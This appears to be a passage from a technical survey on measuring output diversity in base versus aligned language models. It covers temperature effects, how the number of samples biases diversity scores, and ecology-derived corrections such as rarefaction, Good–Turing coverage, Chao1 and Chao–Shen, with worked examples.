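The paper therefore also measured recall, the share of acceptable variety that a model covers, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.8 on stories and from 0.2 to 2 on programming contests. As the temperature rose, recall increased slightly or not at all, then fell. In a toy task where a model wrote two-digit multiplications, recall rose at first and then fell to zero.

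The recall score for code can rise because first tries get worse, since it is the share of problems solved within 100 tries minus the share solved on the first try. On a set of simple Python problems, a small OLMo model had a first-try score of 42.0% and a recall of 36.6 points at a temperature of 1. At 1.6, its recall was 47 points, but its first-try score was 20%. The share of problems solved within 100 tries fell from 79% to 67%, so the higher recall does not show that the model covered more solutions.

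Baldelli and colleagues tested a wider range of temperatures, from 0.5 to 5. They asked each of their 12 models for a single random number from a named distribution, 1,000 times for each of 36 prompts. The table gives the share of outputs that contained a valid number.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 95.5% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 69.1% | 66.3% | 29.0% |
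| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.0% | 77.9% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.6% | 24.5% | 2.0% |

Most models kept producing valid outputs up to a temperature of 1.5, but validity dropped sharply above that. At a temperature of 3, no more than 30% of any model's outputs were valid, and at 5 almost none were. A temperature range that is safe for one model can therefore produce mostly invalid outputs from another, even though all of these models are post-trained.

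The higher temperatures brought the sampled numbers only slightly closer to the requested distribution. For Qwen3 14B, the distance between the two fell from 0.246 at a temperature of 1 to 0.209 at 3. Fine-tuning the same model on examples of random sampling reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, with nearly all outputs valid. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, both fine-tuned versions did better for 10 of the 12 models. Changing the temperature cannot move a number that a model wrongly ranks low above the numbers it ranks higher.

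Fine-tuning can also lower quality. On NoveltyBench, one fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS 20B gave 8.56 distinct answers out of 10 instead of 5.07, but its combined score for diversity and quality fell from 3.79 to 2.18.

Longer outputs probably fail at lower temperatures than these short numbers did, because one bad token can ruin the rest of the output. If each token has a 0.1% chance of doing so, 99.5% of five-token answers would avoid such a token, but only 61% of 500-token answers would. An experimenter should therefore find the usable temperature range on the task under study rather than reuse one from another task.

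### Side effects on length and off-task text

Changing the temperature also changes the probability of the stop token, which can make outputs longer or shorter. Suppose the decoder has only two options at each step, to stop or to continue. At the natural end of an answer, the model stops with a probability of 0.9. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers this to 0.75, so the model runs on past that point more often. In the middle of an answer, where stopping has a probability of 0.001, the same change raises it to 0.031. The chance of getting through 50 such steps without stopping then drops from 95% to 21%. Real vocabularies have thousands of other tokens that also gain probability, so the net effect is hard to predict and the experimenter has to measure it.

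The collaboration study reports both effects. High temperatures made the aligned model write at length, while having the base model write more of the words tended to end outputs early. The study suggests using length to detect outputs that stop too soon, then restarting them. In a diversity comparison, this rule would need to apply to both models, because it changes which outputs count.

These changes in length affect the diversity scores, so each point on a diversity-quality curve needs its own record of mean length, the share of outputs that reached the length limit, and the share that were off task.

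Discarding off-task outputs leaves fewer to score at high temperatures than at low ones. Automatic checks also let some bad outputs through. When asked for a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, GPT-OSS 20B once gave one on the order of $10^{31}$ at a temperature of 1. This answer passed the validity check because a Poisson variable has no upper limit.

### Whether the best temperature depends on the number of samples

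If one good answer out of K is enough, the best temperature can depend strongly on K. When an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose half of the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. At a low temperature, a model solves an easy problem on 90% of attempts and never solves a hard one. At a higher temperature, the rates are 60% and 5%. With one attempt per problem, the model solves 45% of the test at the low temperature and 32.5% at the high one. With 20 attempts, it solves 50% at the low temperature and 82% at the high one, because a hard problem now has a 64% chance of being solved at least once at the high temperature.

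In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success varied with temperature for four models on programming, mathematics and a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. They usually drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every question, success either peaked at one temperature and fell on both sides of it, or was highest at zero. For harder questions, the range of temperatures that worked well was narrower and fewer questions shared a good temperature, though both trends were weak.

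Orly and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide K attempts among several temperatures. This mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. A single temperature chosen separately for each K recovered much of that advantage. They also found that the best choice depended more on K than on how hard the individual questions were, so an experimenter doesn't need to know their difficulty in advance.

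The study didn't compare base models with aligned ones, but its results matter for such comparisons. A temperature that suits an aligned model for one attempt may be too low for 64 attempts, and the base model's best temperature may change by a different amount. Researchers comparing success within K attempts should therefore tune the temperature separately for each model and each K, using questions that are not in the final test.

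The other ways of choosing a temperature don't depend on K. Mean next-token entropy and mean quality per output are averages, so drawing more outputs makes the estimates more precise but doesn't change their expected values. A temperature that gives an average quality of 5 with ten outputs per prompt also does so with a hundred. The diversity score at that temperature may still change with K.

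## How the number of samples per prompt changes the score

A diversity score's expected value is its average over many repeated measurements, each using K new outputs from the same model for the same prompt. For some scores, this value is the same at K = 5 and K = 500. For others, it rises or falls with K, usually by different amounts for a base model and its aligned version, so the gap between the two models also depends on K.

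### Scores that depend on K and scores that don't

Mean pairwise distance doesn't depend on K. Every pair consists of two independent outputs from the same model, so every pair has the same expected distance $\delta$, and so does the average over all pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}[d(x_i,x_j)] = \delta$$

Drawing more outputs makes $D$ less noisy, and it doesn't change the expected value of $D$ if the average leaves out each output's distance to itself, which is 0. Averaging the full K-by-K table of distances includes those zeros, so the expected value becomes $\delta(K-1)/K$ instead of $\delta$. This is 20% too low at K = 5 and 2% at K = 50.

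| Score | As K grows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, self-BLEU averaged over pairs | Stays the same | Every pair has the same expected value |
| Number of distinct answers or clusters | Rises | More draws turn up rarer answers |
| Entropy of the observed answers | Rises | A small sample misses answers and makes others look too common |
| Vendi score | Rises | The same thing happens to the similarities between outputs |
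| Pooled Distinct-n | Falls | Later outputs mostly repeat earlier word sequences |
| Self-BLEU against all other outputs | Usually rises | More reference texts contain more matches |

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both the mean pairwise similarity of 15 outputs per question and the number of distinct outputs among them. Only the mean similarity can be compared with a result from 10 outputs, and only if the questions, settings and embedding model are the same.

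Pooled Distinct-n depends on K, the number of samples per prompt, because adding outputs makes the pooled text longer. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) computes this metric on four-word sequences.

Whether Self-BLEU changes with the number of samples per prompt, K, depends on how it is computed. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) averages BLEU over all pairs of outputs, which makes the expected value independent of K. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compares each of 1,000 texts with 4,999 others at once, so a word sequence counts as a match if any of the others contains it. If each text independently has a 5% chance of containing a given sequence, the chance of a match is $1-0.95^{K-1}$, which is 19% at K = 5 and 92% at K = 50.

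*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation of self-BLEU and "very significant differences" between the versions in different papers. The code released with the original proposal included each text among its own references, which produces very high scores. A self-BLEU value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both K and the code used.

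### The expected number of distinct answers

Suppose a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$. K independent outputs all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^K$. Adding up each answer's chance of appearing at least once gives the expected number of distinct answers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distinct answers}] = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Suppose a base model has 20 equally likely answers to a prompt and its aligned version has 5. The formula gives $20(1-0.95^K)$ for the base model and $5(1-0.8^K)$ for the aligned model.

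| K | Base model | Aligned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 3.36 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 8.03 | 4.46 | 1.80 |
| 16 | 11.2 | 4.86 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 5.00 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 5.00 | 3.98 |

The true ratio is 4, but a study with five outputs per prompt would report 1.35. Five outputs can't contain more than five answers, so most of the base model's variety can't appear in the sample, while the aligned model's count is already close to its own limit. Two studies of these models, one with K = 5 and one with K = 50, could report losses that differ by a factor of almost three even if neither contained an error.

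The mean pairwise distance in this example is 0.95 for the base model and 0.80 for the aligned model at every K, so it has no sample-size bias. However, it makes a fourfold difference in the number of answers look small.

When answers aren't equally likely, K can change which model looks more diverse. Suppose one model has ten equally likely answers, while a second gives the same answer half the time and otherwise picks from 500 rare ones, each with a probability of 0.1%. At K = 5, the expected number of distinct answers is 4.1 for the first model and 3.5 for the second. The two are about equal at K = 13, and at K = 50 they are 9.9 and 25.4. Both rankings are correct for their K, since the first model gives more variety to someone who asks for five ideas and the second to someone who asks for fifty.

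### Why entropy comes out too low

The usual way to estimate the entropy of a model's answers is to count how often each answer appears among the K outputs and put those shares into the entropy formula. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. On average it is too low. With $S$ possible answers and a large K, the shortfall in nats is about

$$\frac{S-1}{2K},$$

a result that Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, trace to work by Miller in 1955 and Basharin in 1959.

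The formula follows from the shape of the entropy function. Each answer contributes $-p\ln p$, a curve that bends downward with second derivative $-1/p$. The observed share of an answer varies around its true probability $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/K$. Random variation around a point on a downward-bending curve lowers the average by about half the variance times the size of the second derivative:

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{p} = \frac{1-p}{2K}$$

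Summed over all $S$ answers, the shortfall is $(S-1)/(2K)$, because the probabilities sum to 1. Even a rare answer contributes almost $1/(2K)$, so the entropy estimate falls further short for the model with more possible answers. That is usually the base model, so a small $K$ hides part of the entropy gap between the two models.

The table gives the exact expected plug-in entropy, in nats, for the models with 20 and 5 equally likely answers.

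| K | Base model | Aligned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 1.38 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2.78 | 1.57 | 1.21 |
| True value | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

With K = 5 samples per prompt, the measured gap is about a quarter of the true gap, and with K = 10 it is a little under half. The approximation works well at K = 50, where it predicts shortfalls of 0.19 nats for the base model and 0.04 for the aligned model, and the exact values are 0.21 and 0.04. At K = 5 it overestimates the base model's shortfall, predicting 1.9 nats when the exact value is 1.5.

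*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in language models. The researchers sampled answers from five instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. The plug-in estimate from ten answers per question, the usual number in this line of research, was on average lower than a reference value computed from 100 answers and the model's probabilities for them.

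The error varied a lot between question sets. For Gemma 3 12B, the typical (root-mean-square) error at ten answers was 0.3 nats on HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, and 1.3 nats on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, which can have up to 15 reference answers. This is consistent with a bias that grows with the number of possible answers, although the error also includes random noise. The true errors are probably larger. McCabe and colleagues found that estimates based on the model's probabilities are also too low at small sample sizes, and even 100 answers can miss rare meanings.

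If a prompt has five or more possible answers, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a sample of ten outputs will miss at least one answer on average.

The grouping step can instead raise the estimate. If the classifier treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers, it splits one group into two, which increases the estimated entropy. An estimate from a small sample is therefore not always too low.

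### The Vendi score

If every pair of outputs is either identical or completely unrelated, the logarithm of the Vendi score equals the plug-in entropy, and the table above applies to it. Real outputs are partly similar, but Farnia and colleagues proved that the expected logarithm of the score still never falls as K grows.

Their proof is short. Suppose each output has an embedding $e_i$ of length 1. The matrix

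$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the table of similarities divided by K, so either one gives the Vendi score. Now take K + 1 outputs and remove one at random. The average of $C$ over all K + 1 possible removals is the matrix for the full set. Entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. The full set therefore has at least as high a log-Vendi score as the smaller sets have on average.

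The theorem doesn't show how large K has to be before the score settles. Farnia and colleagues computed the score for increasingly large samples of images from ImageNet, FFHQ and MS-COCO. The score was still rising substantially at 20,000 images, about the most for which an exact calculation was practical.

#### What carries over to text

The proof requires only independent outputs and a similarity measure that gives each output a similarity of 1 with itself, so it applies to embeddings of text as well as images. The figure of 20,000 can't be applied to text as easily, because it depends on how the study measured similarity.

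The image experiments used a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off exponentially with the squared distance between embeddings. Most studies of text use cosine similarity, and Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, showed that this choice greatly affects how many samples the score needs to settle. With cosine similarity, it needs roughly as many samples as there are entries in an embedding. They tested this on 400,000 paragraphs about 100 countries, written by GPT-4. The score settled quickly with cosine similarity but was still growing at 20,000 paragraphs with a Gaussian kernel.

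Common text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a typical study draws 10 or 16 outputs per prompt. Outputs for a single prompt are usually more alike than paragraphs about 100 countries, so the score may settle with fewer samples, but 16 is probably still too few for a model with varied outputs.

The Vendi scores below give a sense of the scale. They assume, as a simplification, that every pair of outputs from a model is exactly at the mean distance that Karouzos and colleagues measured for Olmo 3, which was 0.32 for the base model and 0.12 for Think.

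| K | Base model | Think | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The real averages at K = 16 were about 3.4 for the base model and 1.8 for the final aligned models. The simplified figures are somewhat high, partly because the outputs for a prompt are unevenly spaced, which lowers the score at the same mean distance. The base model's score should still rise faster than Think's as K grows, even though neither model's pairwise distance changes.

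Wu and Farnia saw a gap widen in this way on real text when they applied their effective number for continuations to Olmo 3 7B and its training data. Each sample paired one continuation with one opening, so the score measured variation across prompts.

| Source of the continuations | 2,500 samples | 20,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.9 | 339.2 |
| Olmo 3, plain sampling | 81.8 | 298.4 |
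| Olmo 3, greedy decoding | 71.9 | 227.4 |

With plain sampling, the model's shortfall relative to its training data grew from 6% at 2,500 samples to 12% at 20,000. With greedy decoding, it grew from 17% to 33%. None of the curves had leveled off, so 12% may also be too low.

A related score, the order-2 Vendi score (also called RKE), is 1 divided by the mean squared similarity over the whole table. Ospanov and Farnia proved that it converges at the same rate whatever the similarity measure. It is still biased at small K, because the table includes each output's similarity of 1 with itself. For the models with 20 and 5 equally likely answers, the score would be about 6.9 and 3.6 at K = 10.

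#### Unequal K after filtering

Keeping only correct answers can leave the models with unequal K. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of 16 answers were correct for the base Olmo 3, compared with about 15 for both Think and Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues report a Vendi score of 1.7 for the base model's correct answers and 1.3 to 1.6 for those of the two aligned models. Having fewer answers lowers the base model's score more, so the gap in variety is probably larger than these scores suggest. Mean pairwise distance avoids this bias but requires at least two correct answers per prompt.

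### Ceilings and the Qwen3-14B study

With $K$ samples per prompt, a count of distinct answers can't exceed $K$, and the plug-in entropy can't exceed $\ln K$. When a model scores near either limit, its true diversity could be slightly higher than the score or many times higher.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1.

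| Measure | Base model | Instruct model | Ceiling at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of clusters | 9.26 | 3.58 | 10 |
| Mean entropy of the clusters, in nats | 2.158 | 0.832 | 2.303 |
| Questions with a single cluster | 1.0% | 28.5% | 100% |

Liu reports this as a 2.6-fold reduction in diversity, but the base model's count is so close to the maximum of 10 that the real reduction may be much larger. If all answers were equally likely, an average of 9.26 clusters would correspond to about 58 possible answers and an average of 3.58 to fewer than 4, a ratio of about 15. Real answers are not equally likely and their number varies by question, so this ratio is not an estimate for Qwen3. Counts near the maximum are also a poor measure of the number of possible answers, because under the same assumption an average of 9.50 instead of 9.26 would correspond to 87 answers instead of 58.

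The ceiling also affects the same study's result for Tulu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The mean count was 9.46 in the base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 after all of post-training. Liu concludes that this training recipe caused very little loss of diversity. It clearly didn't cause a collapse like Qwen's, but with all three counts above 9, a moderate loss could easily go undetected. If all answers were again assumed to be equally likely, 9.46 and 9.31 would correspond to about 81 and 62 answers.

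The share of questions with a single cluster also depends on K. On the full set of 790 questions, it was 46.3% for the instruct model with three outputs, 41.9% with five and 40.0% with ten. If the most common answer to a question had a probability of 90%, the chance of seeing only that answer would fall from 73% with three outputs to 35% with ten. The observed share fell much less, which suggests that the instruct model gives nearly the same answer every time to many of these questions.

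#### The clustering rule

These counts also depend on what the study treats as the same answer. Its main rule puts two answers in one cluster if at least 40% of the distinct pairs of neighboring characters found in either text appear in both. This measures overlap in spelling, so it can easily put two paraphrases in different clusters. When Liu clustered the instruct model's answers by embedding instead, 79% of the 790 questions had a single cluster, compared with 40% under the character rule. On 322 questions, the answers formed several clusters under the character rule but only one by embedding.

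The comparison of base and instruct models used only the character rule. This rule splits paraphrases into separate clusters, which raises both models' counts and could make the gap between them look too small or too large. The base model's 9.26 clusters may include many rewordings of a few answers, so its real number of distinct answers may be well below 58. The rule can also merge clusters as K grows, because an extra answer that resembles one member of each of two clusters joins them.

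Answer length also affects the rule. The main experiments limited answers to 40 tokens. When Liu varied the limit on 50 of the questions, the instruct model's mean count rose from 3.02 at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200, since longer answers have more room for differences in wording. Ten samples can give a count of at most ten, so with a 200-token limit a base model's count could be at most 1.2 times the instruct model's, however diverse its answers were.

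## Choosing the number of samples and correcting for small ones

Drawing the same number of outputs from both models makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't show how many answers the samples missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a sample of soil or water. Most of the corrections below come from ecology and treat each distinct answer as a species.

Suppose an experimenter draws ten outputs from each model for one prompt and groups those with the same meaning into clusters. A singleton is a cluster with one output, and a doubleton is a cluster with two.

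| Model | Cluster sizes | Clusters | Singletons ($f_1$) | Doubletons ($f_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Aligned | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

### Equal K and rarefaction

A fixed K suits comparisons meant for users who will see exactly K outputs. For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues drew ten independent outputs from each model for each of 1,100 prompts. When they compared three models with people on 100 of those prompts, they used eight outputs per model per prompt, because only eight people had answered each one.

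The highest possible count isn't always the right target. For one prompt, the model has to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Ten rolls of a fair die show 8.0 different numbers on average, so a model that always gave ten different numbers would not be rolling fairly.

If one model has more outputs than the other, the experimenter can estimate its score at the smaller K. The best-known formula of this kind comes from programming tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs solves a problem. Generating only k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so they generated $n=200$, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and calculated

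$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for values of k up to 100. The fraction is the share of all k-program subsets that contain no correct program. Each subset is itself a fair sample of size k, so the estimate is right on average.

The shortcut of estimating pass@k as $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives values that are too low on average. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, its true pass@5 is 67%. With ten programs per problem, the subset formula averages 67%, while the shortcut averages 59%.

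Rarefaction applies the same idea to every cluster. If cluster $i$ contains $x_i$ of the $n$ outputs, the expected number of clusters among K of them is

$$\hat S(K) = \sum_i\left[1-\binom{n-x_i}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}\right].$$

HD-D uses the same sum, but for words instead of answers. For K = 5, a cluster of one has a 50% chance of appearing in the subset, the cluster of two 78% and the cluster of three 92%. The base model's expected count is therefore $0.92+0.78+5\times0.50=4.19$, and the aligned model's is 2.78.

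Rarefaction assumes that the outputs are independent draws at the same settings. It can only estimate scores for smaller samples, and it often narrows the gap between models. In this example, the ratio of base to aligned clusters falls from 1.75 at K = 10 to 1.51 at K = 5.

For a score that doesn't group outputs into clusters, such as the Vendi score, the experimenter can compute the score on many random subsets of K outputs and average the results. *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort*, a study of microbial data, used 1,000 random subsets, each the size of the smallest sample.

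#### Unequal K after filtering

Removing bad outputs usually leaves the models with unequal K, as it did when Karouzos and colleagues kept only Olmo 3's correct answers. Suppose a quality filter leaves six base outputs in five clusters but keeps all ten aligned outputs in four. The raw counts, 5 and 4, make the models look similar, but at K = 6 the aligned model's expected count is 3.07.

Dropping prompts for which the base model produces fewer than two acceptable outputs restricts the comparison to prompts that it handles well. The experimenter can instead keep sampling until each model has K acceptable outputs, and report how many attempts that took. This measures how varied the acceptable outputs are. To measure what a user gets from ten attempts, the experimenter should count the distinct acceptable answers among each model's first ten outputs, without equalizing the number of acceptable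 outputs between models.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Ten outputs may include almost everything one model is likely to write but only a small part of what another would. Coverage measures this as the total probability of the answers that have already appeared, which equals the chance that the next output repeats one of them.

The Good–Turing estimate of coverage comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking:

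$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

This works because any of the outputs could equally well have come last. The last output is new only if no other output matches it, making it a singleton. The share of singletons therefore estimates the chance that an output is new. In the example, coverage is 50% for the base model and 80% for the aligned model.

A sample can have high coverage and still miss most of the possible answers. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes a hypothetical community in which three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the individuals and 100 rare species share the rest. A sample with only the three common species has 95% coverage but contains 3 of the 103 species.

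To compare models at equal coverage, the experimenter shrinks the better-covered sample until its coverage matches the other's. The rarefaction formula gives the expected number of clusters at each smaller size, and the coverage at that size is one minus the expected number of new clusters from one more output. For the aligned model, the formula gives 1.64 clusters with two outputs and 2.10 with three. The third output adds 0.46, so coverage with two outputs is about 54%. At roughly 50% coverage, the base model has seven clusters and the aligned model has fewer than two.

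Comparing models at equal K can give the opposite ranking from comparing them at equal coverage. *On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) showed this for ecological samples. Of the previous section's two models, one has ten equally likely answers and the other has a common answer and 500 rare ones. The first gives more distinct answers at K = 5, but at 80% coverage it has 8 and the second has about 300. Equal K measures the variety a user sees in a few attempts, and equal coverage measures how many distinct answers make up a given share of the model's output.

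#### Coverage applied to factual claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used equal coverage to compare 27 post-trained models on 155 topics. They gave every model the same 200 requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. They split the responses into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that implied each other. Their diversity score was the exponential of the entropy of these groups, which is the effective number of groups.

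They argue that an equal number of claims makes a less diverse model look better than it should, because its sample is more complete. For each topic, they therefore reduced every model's claims to the lowest coverage that any model reached, using a refined estimate of coverage:

$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1/n}{1+r}, \qquad r=\frac{2f_2}{f_1(n-1)}$$

In the ten-output example, this gives 52% for the base model and 82% for the aligned model.

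When samples are cut to a common level of coverage, one poorly covered source can force large cuts to all the others. Wright and colleagues' web search results had much lower coverage than the models, so they left search out when setting the common level. This put search at a disadvantage, but its results were still more diverse than any model's. Newer model versions were generally more diverse than older ones, and larger models less diverse than smaller ones.

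The coverage estimate assumes independent draws, but each response contained about 40 claims, which aren't independent because a model writes them to fit together. Each topic combined 200 differently worded requests, so the scores don't measure per-prompt diversity. The study doesn't include base models, but its method would suit a comparison of base and aligned models that samples hundreds of outputs per prompt.

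### Estimating how many answers are missing

Chao1 estimates the total number of answers, including those that never appeared. If many answers appeared once and few appeared twice, many more are probably missing. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, give the formula as

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao1}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

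where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed number of clusters. If there are no doubletons, $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ replaces the last fraction. The estimate is $7+0.9\times25/2=18.3$ answers for the base model and $4+0.9\times4/2=5.8$ for the aligned model. The ratio between them is 3.1, compared with 1.75 for the raw counts.

Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total number of clusters, because a sample can miss a very large number of extremely rare answers. Predicting the number of clusters in a somewhat larger sample is safer. Chiu and Chao advise predicting for no more than two or three times the original sample size, so ten outputs can support a prediction for at most 20 or 30.

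The formula also depends on accurate clustering. If a classifier mistakenly separates the base model's two matching outputs, the sample has seven singletons and no doubletons, and Chao1 rises from 18.3 to 26.9. Such errors are likely, since even NoveltyBench's classifier, which was trained for this task, makes them.

Chiu and Chao show how much false singletons can distort diversity estimates. They compared viruses in pig feces and reclaimed water, where sequencing errors can make a known type look like a new one. They then estimated the true number of singletons from the numbers of types that appeared two, three and four times.

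| Sample | Chao1 from the original counts | Chao1 from the corrected counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pig feces | 62,057 | 10,261 |
| Reclaimed water | 70,299 | 7,134 |

The correction reduced both estimates by more than 80% and reversed their order. It depends on reliable counts of the less rare types, which ten outputs can't provide. With so few outputs, it is better to check by hand whether the singletons are really different.

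McCabe and colleagues describe a simpler estimate, which divides the observed number of clusters by the Good–Turing coverage. It gives $7/0.5=14$ answers for the base model and $4/0.8=5$ for the aligned model. The estimate assumes that all answers are about equally common, and it tends to be too low when they aren't. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how many distinct outputs a model could produce, warns that Good–Turing estimates can have extremely high variance. An estimate from a single prompt is therefore unreliable, and the experimenter should average estimates over many prompts.

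### Correcting entropy

The Miller–Madow correction adds back the expected shortfall in plug-in entropy, with the observed number of clusters in place of the unknown true number:

$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{S_{\text{obs}}-1}{2n}$$

This correction raises the base model's entropy from 1.83 to $1.83+6/20=2.13$ nats and the aligned model's from 1.09 to $1.09+3/20=1.24$ nats. The gap widens from 0.75 to 0.90 nats.

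*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes that Miller's original correction assumed a known, finite number of categories. If the observed number is used instead, the correction is too small whenever the sample misses answers. For the previous section's models with 20 and 5 equally likely answers, the correction raises the average gap at ten outputs from 0.64 nats to about 0.82, but the true gap is 1.39.

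The Chao–Shen estimator uses coverage instead. It multiplies each cluster's observed share $\hat p_i$ by $\hat C$ to leave room for missing answers, then gives rare clusters more weight because samples often miss answers like them:

$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C\hat p_i\ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}$$

With the Good–Turing coverages of 50% and 80%, it gives 2.57 nats for the base model and 1.42 for the aligned model.

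In McCabe and colleagues' tests with ten answers per question, the Chao–Shen correction lowered the typical error for Gemma 3 12B on BioASQ from 1.3 nats to 1.0. Their version, which also uses the similarities between answers to estimate how many are missing, lowered it to 0.8. It had the lowest average error for all five models on all four question sets, though its error on BioASQ was still large. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines similar information and finds that the gains come mainly at the smallest sample sizes.

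#### An estimate from matching pairs

Chiu and Chao also describe an effective number that requires no guess about missing answers. It is one divided by the share of output pairs that match:

$$\hat D_2 = \left[\sum_i\frac{x_i(x_i-1)}{n(n-1)}\right]^{-1}$$

The base model has $3\times2+2\times1=8$ ordered matching pairs out of 90, so its score is $90/8\approx11.3$. The aligned model has 32, so its score is $90/32\approx2.8$. Rare answers have little influence on this score, so it suits small samples. With many prompts, the experimenter should average the share of matching pairs across prompts before inverting it, because a prompt with no matches would otherwise give an infinite score.

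| Score from the same ten outputs | Base | Aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed clusters | 7 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Chao1 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Effective number from plug-in entropy | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Effective number after Miller–Madow | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Effective number after Chao–Shen | 13.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Effective number from matching pairs | 11.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

These scores don't all estimate the same quantity, but comparing them can reveal errors. For any true distribution, the effective number from matching pairs can't exceed the one from entropy. The base model's matching-pairs estimate of 11.3 is higher than its Miller–Madow estimate of 8.5, which suggests that the Miller–Madow correction is still too small, although ten outputs are too few to be sure.

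### When almost every output is unique

If none of the ten outputs match, the corrections have almost nothing to work with. A single matching pair changes most of them dramatically.

| Estimate from ten outputs | No matches | One matching pair |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing coverage | 0% | 20% |
| Clusters divided by coverage | Undefined | 45 |
| Chao1 | 50.5 | 37.8 |
| Effective number after Miller–Madow | 15.7 | 13.0 |
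| Effective number from matching pairs | Infinite | 45 |

A model with 1,000 equally likely answers and one with a million would both usually produce the results in the first column. The base version of Qwen3-14B, which averaged 9.26 clusters out of ten, was close to this. The options are to draw many more outputs, use a broader definition of "the same answer", or report only that diversity is above what the sample can measure.

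With few samples, an estimate can be consistent between runs and still be inaccurate. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports that the plug-in estimate of a measure of information in neural networks varied less between runs when the data were sparse, even though its bias was greatest then. On the sparsest data, the Miller–Madow correction was so large that it made the average estimate negative. Similarly, the plug-in entropy of ten unique outputs is always exactly $\ln 10$, whatever the model's true entropy.

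### Splitting a budget between prompts and samples

With a budget of $B$ outputs per model, more outputs per prompt means fewer prompts. Suppose the true difference between the models varies across prompts with standard deviation $\tau$, and sampling adds noise with variance of about $\sigma^2/K$ to each prompt's difference. With $P=B/K$ prompts, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}{P}} = \sqrt{\frac{K\tau^2+\sigma^2}{B}}.$$

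For a fixed budget, the error grows with K. The table assumes $B=10{,}000$, $\tau=0.2$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.020 |

For a score that doesn't depend on K, the number of samples per prompt, such as mean pairwise distance, many prompts with few samples each work best. For a count of distinct answers, K must be at least as large as the number of outputs the question is about, because adding prompts reduces noise but not bias.

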